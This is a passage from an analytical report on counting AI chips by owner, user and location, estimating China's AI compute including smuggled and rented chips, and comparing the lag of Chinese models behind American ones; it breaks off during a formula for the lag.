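Epoch AI counts chips by owner by dividing its estimates of each manufacturer's sales among buyers. It relies on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company rather than to the developer, so the chips OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's, and the Johor cluster counts as Oracle's.

Here is how the result compares with the two counts by location:

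| Count | United States | China | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters | 75% | 15% | March 2025 |
| Customs records and domestic production | 72% | about 10% | Supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 |
| Owners | over 70% for five companies alone | just over 5% | End of 2025 |

The two American figures are similar, but one measures ownership and the other location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, not counting CoreWeave, xAI and other American owners. Only about 67% was in the United States, so if both estimates are right, American companies must own a good deal of compute abroad.

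China's share by location is about twice its share by ownership. Part of the gap may come from smuggled chips, which Epoch AI leaves out of its main ownership figures but which can appear in Chinese import records. The two counts also cover different periods, and the ownership count leaves out Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei.

Epoch AI treats the company that appears to control a cluster as its owner, without applying strict legal criteria. Outside investors may own part of the cluster, as they will with Meta's planned Hyperion data centre. A large "Other" category contains buyers that Epoch AI can't separate, including CoreWeave, which had 850 megawatts of data centres in operation. It also contains most of the projects Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Governments outside the United States support these projects, but companies seem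 to own most of them.

Some owners are hard to assign to a country. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed's chips are Singaporean if classified by where the company is registered, but they may be Chinese by both ownership and use if the suspected ties are real.

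It is sometimes fairly clear which of two owners has more compute even when their published intervals overlap. Part of the uncertainty about each owner's Nvidia chips comes from not knowing exactly how many Nvidia made, and an error in that total moves every owner's figure in the same direction. This applies less to comparisons between the United States and China, because much of China's compute comes from Huawei, and errors in the Huawei estimates are independent of errors in the Nvidia estimates.

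### Who uses them?

No public dataset assigns the world's chips to countries by user. Cloud companies know who rents from them but rarely publish it, and foreign users can travel to where the chips are instead of connecting from abroad. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the results home. Neither customs records nor ownership data would show who used the chips in such a case.

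The effect on a total can be large. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by a newsletter on Chinese technology, defines China's compute as the chips inside China plus those that Chinese users reach remotely. If Chinese users have all the chips inside the country, then:

total by user = chips inside China ÷ (1 − rented share of the total)

ChinaTalk estimated the rented share at over a third in April 2026. In November, the introduction to its *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put the share at two-fifths, while *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and put it at roughly a fifth. If the share is a fifth, the total is 1.25 times the number of chips in China; if it is two-fifths, the total is 1.67 times that number, a third higher. The drop from April to the new model's figure mostly shows how uncertain the estimate is, and is not evidence that renting fell.

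American law has adopted a version of the user rule. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of compute. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that a company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. ByteDance therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

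The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Only 200 of Nvidia's B300s, which score 60,000 each, would reach the same limit. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't get around it by splitting a cluster among several buildings.

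ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't yet cover data centres in the United States, but expects the government to clarify this. Until then, ByteDance could give up chips in Johor and rent the same number in Virginia. Counted by location, Malaysia's total would fall and the American total would rise. Counted by user, China's total would stay the same. A forecaster who saw only the location data would wrongly conclude that American developers had gained compute.

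### Where is the developer based?

The fourth rule adds up the training compute of each country's models instead of counting chips. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg applies this rule to Epoch AI's database of notable models. If developers from two countries built a model together, each country gets half of the model's compute. By this measure, the United States and China now account for nearly all training compute in the database.

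The sum includes only models whose training compute someone has estimated, and the largest developers often publish too little to allow an estimate. A single missing model can change each country's share. If a year's known models add up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the United States and 0.5 × 10^26 for China, the American share is 91%. Adding one American run of 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's if it used Blackwells, would raise the American share to 98% and lower China's from 9% to 2%, even though China's total stayed the same.

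Counting models instead of compute avoids the need for the missing estimates but gives small and large models equal weight. MUFG's chart of notable language models, which uses Epoch AI's data for 2025, shows 104 from the United States and 62 from China. China's share of the two countries' total is 37%, several times its share of chips by any of the counts above. Neither adding up the models' compute nor counting the models includes the compute that developers use for experiments and for serving users.

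### Does hosting chips lead to strong models?

If having chips in a country were enough, the countries with the most data centres would also produce the most models. MUFG's charts allow a rough comparison. The capacity index covers all cloud computing, not just AI:

| Country | Cloud capacity (United States = 100) | Notable language models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 104 |
| China | 35 | 62 |
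| United Kingdom | 18 | 2 |
| Germany | 16 | at most 6 |
| Japan | 9 | not listed |
| France | 7 | at most 6 |
| South Korea | not listed | 9 |

The six models listed for Europe in the chart come from Germany and France. The United States and China lead in both columns, but there is no clear pattern among the others. South Korea has more models than the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe put together, but it isn't included in the capacity chart. Japan ranks third in MUFG's projections of AI spending for 2025–26, at $150 billion, but has no models on the list. That spending may still lead to models later, since data centres take time to build. The models in the database aren't necessarily near the frontier.

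Southeast Asia is the clearest example of a region that imports many AI chips but produces few models. Relative to GDP, Singapore is the third-largest importer, Malaysia the fourth, Thailand the fifth and Indonesia the eighth, McGuire told ChinaTalk. None of the four appears on MUFG's list of model-producing countries. McGuire thinks demand from China moved to the region after the export controls, which would explain why the chips had so little effect on local models. The Johor cluster brings Malaysia construction work, taxes and a large electricity bill, but the resulting models belong to ByteDance.

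In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and several American partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. By location its chips will belong to the United Arab Emirates, but OpenAI's models may get much of the benefit. The chips also depend on American permission. The November rule requires a licence for the Emirates too, except in transactions that involve only preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). War is another risk that depends on location. In April 2026 Epoch AI expected that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction.

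The Emirates had already produced a well-known model without using local chips. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in 2023 after training it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. The model has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion pieces of text, so the earlier formula gives its training compute:

6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

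The model's training compute counts as Emirati if it is assigned by the developer's headquarters, but American companies owned the chips. The model was one of the strongest open models of its time and was trained with less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute.

Mistral AI, France's best-known developer, also started on other people's machines. In 2023 it thanked CoreWeave and the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, for help with its first model. For a company of that size, being able to rent chips mattered more than having them in France. Training a frontier model today takes far more chips, and a small developer would have to outbid OpenAI and Anthropic for them.

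These cases suggest that hosting chips is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing good models. Every one of these developers still had to get compute from somewhere, so the cases don't show that compute is unimportant. The strong link between chips and models in the United States is also partly reverse causation, because cloud companies build data centres where their largest customers want them.

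Most countries host no AI data centres. In a 2025 mapping of public cloud services, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu found AI chips in only a little over 30 countries. The mapping doesn't cover clusters that companies or universities keep for their own use, so a country without a public cloud region may still have some chips. Developers in the remaining countries can rent chips abroad, as the makers of Falcon did, but either the chips' owner or the government that licenses the chips can refuse.

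## How much AI compute does China have?

Chinese companies probably had access to 2 to 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, when the world total was about 20 million. By autumn 2026, they likely had access to between 3.5 and 5 million. Published figures vary more than these ranges, largely because some count only chips inside China while others also count chips that Chinese users rent abroad.

ChinaTalk made two estimates of China's AI compute in April 2026, one by adding up chips and one by adding up the work the chips do. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers brought in. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, produced a higher count in the autumn. The Chinese government publishes its own total in exaflops (EFLOPS), each a billion billion operations per second.

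| Count | Date | Million H100e | Rented chips included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, converted | End of 2025 | 1.6 | Probably not |
| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips | End of 2025 | about 2 | No |
| ChinaTalk, from chips | End of 2025 | 2.8 | Yes |
| ChinaTalk, from workloads | Early 2026 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Chinese government, converted | September 2026 | 2.6 | Probably not |
| IFP | Autumn 2026 | 4.6 | Yes |
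| ChinaTalk, implied by newer model | November 2026 | about 6 | Yes |

### Counting chips by how China got them

ChinaTalk's chip count has four parts:

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
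| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the most certain part of the estimate because the sellers are public companies. Chinese buyers obtained about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted sales of the chip in October 2022. Nvidia then sold China 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, which complied with the rules because they had slower connections between chips. After the United States tightened the rules a year later, Nvidia sold China 1.5 million of the slower H20s, which make up almost half of the legal total.

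Huawei accounts for 78% of the domestic compute, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the stronger 910Cs. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, is second. It sold 470,000 chips, over a third as many as Huawei, but they provide only a tenth as much compute. The sales figures for several smaller makers stop around mid-2025, so the domestic total is probably a little low.

The range for the total looks too wide. Its ends match the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, as if the four estimates had to be all too low or all too high. If the errors are independent, combining them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

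ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 1.8 million H100e inside the country, excluding rented chips. Epoch AI's figure is about 2 million, because it estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled in and expects these to be a third of the total. The two estimates were bound to be close because ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's figures for legal purchases and Huawei chips.

### Estimating what smugglers hide

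For 2024, ChinaTalk used the Center for a New American Security's (CNAS) estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips and treated all of them as H100s or the equally fast H200s. About a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were older A100s, so Epoch AI converts it to about 103,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation with random draws, the method Epoch AI uses for some chipmakers' sales. The median of 200,000 runs was 240,000 H100e. After news broke that Supermicro executives had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised the simulation's lower bound, and the median rose to 312,000.

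A higher minimum raises the median even if the maximum stays the same. For example, a quantity that is equally likely to be anywhere between 100,000 and 400,000 has a median of 250,000. If the minimum rises to 200,000, the median rises to 300,000.

A single case arguably should have had less effect. If the simulation had already allowed for large undiscovered schemes, finding one would mostly have moved chips from the hidden count to the known count. The amount that reached China is also less certain than the dollar figure suggests. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly claim in the indictment only that $510 million of servers reached China, although other passages imply that they believe at least half of the total did.

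Epoch AI's model allows for undiscovered smuggling directly:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Public allegations of smuggling up to the end of 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100e. Half of this comes from the Supermicro case and another 111,000 from Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that may have Chinese owners. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If half of the alleged compute reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the estimate is 564,000 H100e, close to the model's median of 530,000 for this method.

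The estimate of smuggled compute depends most on the assumed detection rate. The same allegations imply a total of 1.4 million H100e at a rate of 10%, but 176,000 at 80%. Epoch AI based its central figure of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

It therefore also estimated smuggling from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of dealers journalists had found by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000 H100e. Combining the two methods produced the final estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

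The gap between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates comes mainly from 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 280,000 chips that year, compared with ChinaTalk's 216,000, and assumes that more of them were Blackwells. The gap is therefore wider in compute, at 480,000 H100e compared with 312,000. Both estimates build on the CNAS work, so they may share some of its errors.

Documents that name specific chips reveal very little of this trade. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes what C4ADS found in trade and purchasing records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the group traced 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, to Chinese universities and research institutes. It also found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that passed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Purchases through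 shell companies were the largest category.

### How much do Chinese companies rent?

ChinaTalk simulated rentals too. It gave each known overseas project a range of sizes and added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. The largest unknown was ByteDance's cluster in Johor. ChinaTalk then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. It asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would say.

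*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* approaches the question from the supply side, starting with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million, and subtracting the compute set aside for leading American developers leaves about 9 million. ChinaTalk's estimate would be 11% of that, which is plausible, but a ceiling of 9 million is too high to show whether the real figure was half a million or two million.

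Later evidence suggests that the April estimate was too high. In November, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting about 1.2 million H100e suitable for training advanced models. It also used Epoch AI's data to count 0.7 million H100e added between January and October at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, that probably have Chinese tenants. If Chinese companies rent all of that added compute, they were renting only about 0.5 million H100e at the start of the year, which is below ChinaTalk's April range.

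ChinaTalk also changed its view on whether rented chips can be used for large-scale training. In April it wrote that delays in sending data between China and distant data centres would probably prevent this. A reader objected that the delays don't prevent training, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad matter more. By November, ChinaTalk estimated that rented clusters made up a third of the compute China could use to train its most advanced models. It cited an analysis that found signs of four Chinese developers having trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, which they can only rent or smuggle.

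### Working backwards from what the chips do

ChinaTalk's other April estimate starts from the computing that Chinese AI services and developers need. Its writer didn't see the chip count until he had finished his own. ChinaTalk calculates as follows:

- Serving users keeps 237,000 H100e busy at any moment.
- Chips that serve users are busy 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e.
- Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, they need another 128,000 H100e.
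- Together, these come to about 558,000 H100e.
- Only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, so the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million.

Many of these inputs are guesses. For the largest kind of inference, work for businesses at 50,000 H100e, ChinaTalk assumes Chinese demand is 40% of American demand. The training figure starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. ChinaTalk raised this by half because it suspects Chinese developers understate their compute.

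The last step has by far the largest effect. ChinaTalk took the 20% figure from conversations and commonly cited ranges. Using 10% instead would give 5.6 million H100e, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

That step also appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already includes chips that sit idle between requests or training runs, but ChinaTalk's 20% refers to chips in use at a given moment. Training uses an average of 34,000 H100e over the year (298 million hours ÷ 8,760), so the compute in use is 237,000 + 34,000 = 271,000 H100e. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half of ChinaTalk's estimate.

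The calculation could still be right if only 20% of China's chips are serving users or assigned to training. But then it would be hard to explain why Chinese companies pay for so many smuggled and rented chips. The close match between the two April estimates therefore only weakly supports the 2.8 million figure.

### What the official figures measure

The reader who questioned ChinaTalk's view of training also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. To convert this into H100e, we need to know which precision it uses. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 and specifies 16-bit operations. *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (ServerNews, 2026) reports 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026, up 177% from a year earlier, which implies 789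 EFLOPS for June 2025. The two sources' figures therefore almost certainly belong to the same series, and the speech's 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 fits between them.

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI:

1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) = 1.6 million H100e

This is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If officials get their data from Chinese data centres, the official figure is a better check than the workload estimate, because it doesn't depend on Nvidia's accounts or on guesses about smuggling. A data centre's operator would report a machine's speed even if the machine had been smuggled in.

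Part of the match may be luck, though. The official total rose by 802 EFLOPS, or about 810,000 H100e, in the second half of 2025. Huawei produced at most 610,000 H100e in the whole year, and the United States had blocked H20 exports in April. Data centres may have installed older stock or smuggled chips, or officials may have started counting more sites.

A separate series from the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur is somewhat lower than the official count. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives their forecast of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, which implies 1,371 for 2025. The official count passed that forecast by the end of September, reaching 2,592 EFLOPS, or 2.6 million H100e, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). Both series point to roughly 10,000 EFLOPS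 by 2030, or about 10 million H100e, which is less than half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

China's official compute figures are far higher than its total on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, partly because the TOP500 measures more demanding calculations at 64-bit precision. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compares the official figure in spring 2026, 1,882 EFLOPS, with about 0.3 EFLOPS for all Chinese machines on the list. The Star estimates that China's total would fall to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS at 64-bit precision.

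Even after this adjustment, the official total is 400 to 700 times the total on the TOP500 list. Jack Dongarra, the list's co-founder, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines because of political tensions and export controls. The list therefore can't be used to estimate China's AI compute or its growth.

### Why the autumn counts are higher

IFP's count of 4.6 million H100e includes about 1 million rented abroad, close to ChinaTalk's April estimate. The increase is therefore in chips inside China, and a rough calculation with figures from other sources explains most of it:

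| Component | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Inside China at the end of 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 0.9 |
| Another year of smuggling at ChinaTalk's 2025 rate | 0.3 |
| Rented abroad (IFP) | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.0 |

Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimates instead would add about 0.4 million. Other Chinese chipmakers and the few H200s that reached China could account for the rest.

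IFP's figure leaves 3.6 million H100e inside China, a million more than the official total for September. Chips waiting for installation could account for most of that gap. If China's stock grows about 2.5-fold a year and installation takes three months, 80% of the chips, or 2.9 million H100e, are running.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also gives a figure of 4.6 million for China, but it counts chips instead of H100e and refers to the end of 2025. That is close to the total in ChinaTalk's data, where legal, smuggled and domestic chips add up to about 4.8 million. Many of these are H20s or weak domestic models, so they average less than 0.4 H100e each. A reader who mistook the CSIS figure for H100e would overestimate China's compute by a factor of about 2.5.

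ChinaTalk's newer model implies the highest total. It estimates that rentals make up roughly a fifth of China's compute, so 1.2 million H100e of rentals would mean a total of 6 million. The stock inside China would then have grown from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e in eleven months, an increase of more than three times Huawei's output for the year, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Both inputs are rounded, and the total is sensitive to the rental share. If rentals were a quarter of China's compute, the total would be 4.8 million.

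IFP expects the total to reach 8.8 million H100e in 2027, with rentals rising from 1 million to 2.8 million. Rentals would account for more than two-fifths of the growth, so the forecast depends heavily on American policy. IFP was still calling for limits on such rentals when it published the count, so the forecast doesn't include the effect of November's licence rule.

The rule's effect is hard to predict. Existing providers have 90 days to get licences, and they don't need one for compute that only ranks or recommends content. That exemption could be important, because the operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes that company is ByteDance. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers a middle path between strict enforcement and deal-making with China the most likely outcome.

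The US Commerce Department had already blocked one large increase before the rule, by returning applications from ByteDance and Alibaba without acting on them. The companies had applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute available to Chinese companies abroad.

### How Nvidia can sell nothing in China and still have a large share

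Figures for Nvidia's share of Chinese shipments in 2026 range from zero to about a third, and both can be accurate if they are based on different counts. Nvidia counts only its own sales to Chinese customers, so if a smuggler buys its chips in Malaysia and takes them to Shenzhen, Nvidia records no sale in China. An analyst who counts chips arriving in China would include them.

Suppose Nvidia made no legal sales in China for a year and smuggling continued at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate. Smugglers would bring in 280,000 Nvidia chips while Huawei made 1.5 million Ascends. Nvidia chips would make up 16% of the combined total but 35% of the compute, because the smuggled chips are much faster than Ascends. Counting chips from other Chinese makers would lower both shares.

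Legal sales were small but not zero in 2026, because Nvidia delivered some licensed Hopper chips before it stopped shipments. Analysts also disagree about whether to count graphics cards such as the RTX Pro 5500 as AI chips. According to ServerNews, Huawei claimed in February that its Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in Chinese sales. Even if that is correct, Huawei may not have supplied most of China's new compute, because sales figures leave out smuggled and rented chips.

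### How much can Huawei add?

Epoch AI based its forecast for Huawei's 2026 output on the memory the company can get. It matched each type of memory to the chips that could use it:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
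| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column applies each chip's speed and adds up to about 870,000 H100e, almost the same as Epoch AI's total of 880,000.

The estimate for the 910C starts from China's stockpile of 13 million foreign HBM stacks, which hold 16 gigabytes (GB) each. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million GB. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used part of this in 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. With a packaging yield of 80%, the calculation is:

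memory used = (300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB

chips from the remainder = (166 million − 122 million) ÷ 128 × 0.8 ≈ 280,000

Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) smuggled into China in 2025 left enough stockpiled HBM to make another 150,000 chips. It calls this estimate highly speculative because it infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

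Logic dies are less of a problem. Patel and colleagues estimated that making millions of Ascend dies a month would require at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. They expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026.

Huawei's output may grow surprisingly little after this year. The foreign stockpile should run out in 2026, and Huawei's published plans include no later chips with slower memory. If the company relied only on Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to make about 1 million H100e in 2028, barely more than in 2026, while Nvidia makes nearly 100 million. Epoch AI splits the gap into two parts:

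Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per GB of HBM

| Year | Usable HBM | Compute per GB | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73× | 2.7× | about 200× |
| 2028 | 11× | 9× | about 100× |

The 2026 ratio covers only Ascends with Chinese HBM, so it is much larger than the 25-fold gap in this year's expected production. In this model, China's HBM supply improves quickly by 2028, but Nvidia's chips also improve, so Huawei narrows the gap by only a factor of two. More memory alone would then help Huawei less than it does now. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese makers in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

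Huawei's outlook is better when measured by memory bandwidth. Its output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, because the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips has improved more slowly than their arithmetic speed. The H100e totals therefore probably understate how much Huawei's chips will contribute to running models.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year, at most 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. McGuire's analysis for CFR also projects that Huawei will fall further behind, to 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027, even if it doubles its output to 4 million chips.

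IFP appears more optimistic about Chinese chips. It expects American designs to provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027, which leaves 3.1 million H100e from Chinese designs. China had 0.9 million at the end of 2025, and Huawei should add about another 0.9 million in 2026. The remaining 1.3 million would have to come from Huawei's 2027 production and from its rivals. That would be difficult with Chinese HBM alone, but possible if Huawei keeps making chips with slower memory.

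Chinese chips may also do less useful work than their speed suggests. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Which missing facts matter most?

Rentals and smuggling account for over three-quarters of the width of ChinaTalk's range. The low and high estimates differ by 1.2 million H100e for rentals, 1.15 million for smuggling, 540,000 for domestic chips, and 175,000 for legal purchases.

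Customer records from data centres in Southeast Asia would help most in estimating how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. They would be especially useful because that compute appears to be concentrated in a few places. ChinaTalk finds that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The new American rule should make such records easier to get. Data centres that don't answer questions about their customers risk being treated as violators, and exporters must file monthly reports on exempt shipments to several countries. But the Commerce Department might not publish what it learns.

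The most useful missing number for estimating smuggling is the share of smuggled chips that investigators detect, which nobody can observe directly. Analysts could do without it if China published how many chips of each type its large AI computing centres contain, because they could then subtract legal imports and domestic production to estimate how many were smuggled in. 24 Chasa reports that China has 52 such centres with more than 10,000 chips each. The government has little reason to publish the counts, since they would show American investigators which chips had evaded export controls.

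## Does the American lead in compute explain the American lead in models?

Compute probably explains why American models are ahead, but it doesn't easily explain why they are only about half a year ahead. ServerNews reports that IFP puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16-fold and the lag of the best Chinese models at about 6.5 months. If capability depended only on compute, and developers in both countries used equally good methods, a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about a year. Some of the difference between the expected and estimated leads may be measurement error, since other estimates of the lag range from four to ten months. The rest would have to come from something that lets Chinese developers get more capability from the same amount of compute.

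### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI has the longest record of how far Chinese models lag American ones. For each day, it takes the best ECI score of any Chinese model and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time between the two days. From 2023 to late 2025 it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

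The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The model scored 151.6 in the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's data. The best American models had scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it came out, and the lag grew by a day for each day without a better Chinese model.

A forecaster who starts from the gap in points gets a longer lag from the same data. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, 7.8 points more than Kimi K2.6. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that gap is almost seven months of progress.

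Both calculations are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, contrasts this with the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's best model. In June 2026, for example, Elon Musk expected China to match that month's frontier by early 2027, a forward-looking gap of more than half a year. This gap is a forecast, so it depends on assumptions about future compute and talent.

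The measured lag between models also depends on the rule for calling two models equal. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones between January and May 2026. It re-estimated all the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the re-estimates. This rule gave an average lag of four months. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. The comparison is a useful guide to China's lag behind the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the leading American ones are closed.

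The choice of tests makes a larger difference. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Chinese developers may be training for the public tests, possibly without meaning to. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI evaluator, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, close to the private-test result.

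Stanford University's AI Index compares American and Chinese models by their ratings on the website Arena, rather than by a lag in months. Arena's users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. According to War on the Rocks, the 2026 index found a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, down from 17% in 2023. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reported the index's findings.

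The percentage means little, because ratings of this kind have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the percentage without changing a single vote. A more useful figure is how often people would prefer the better model:

share of votes = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference in ratings ÷ 400))

Top ratings are around 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which means the American model would win about 56% of votes. This advantage is small, but it may be larger on difficult work, because many voters ask questions that both models can answer well.

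Two other estimates appeared in the summer and autumn of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a gap of 4.4 months between open and closed models by fitting METR's time horizons. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy.

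| Estimate | What it compares | Lag (months) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | 2023 to late 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule | January to May 2026 |
| Tveit Ihle | Public tests | 4–6 | First half of 2026 |
| Tveit Ihle | Private tests | 8–10 | First half of 2026 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models | about 8 | May 2026 |
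| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight and closed models | 4–7 | Mid-2026 |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models | 4.4 | September 2026 |
| IFP | Best Chinese and American models | 6.5 | Autumn 2026 |

All of these compare models that outsiders could test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often withhold their best models for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Its writer's personal estimate is that this adds two months to the lead.

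### What should a 16-fold advantage produce?

Suppose American effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and China has less by a factor r. American developers had China's present level some time ago, and the formula gives how long:

lag in years = ln(r) ÷ ln(g)

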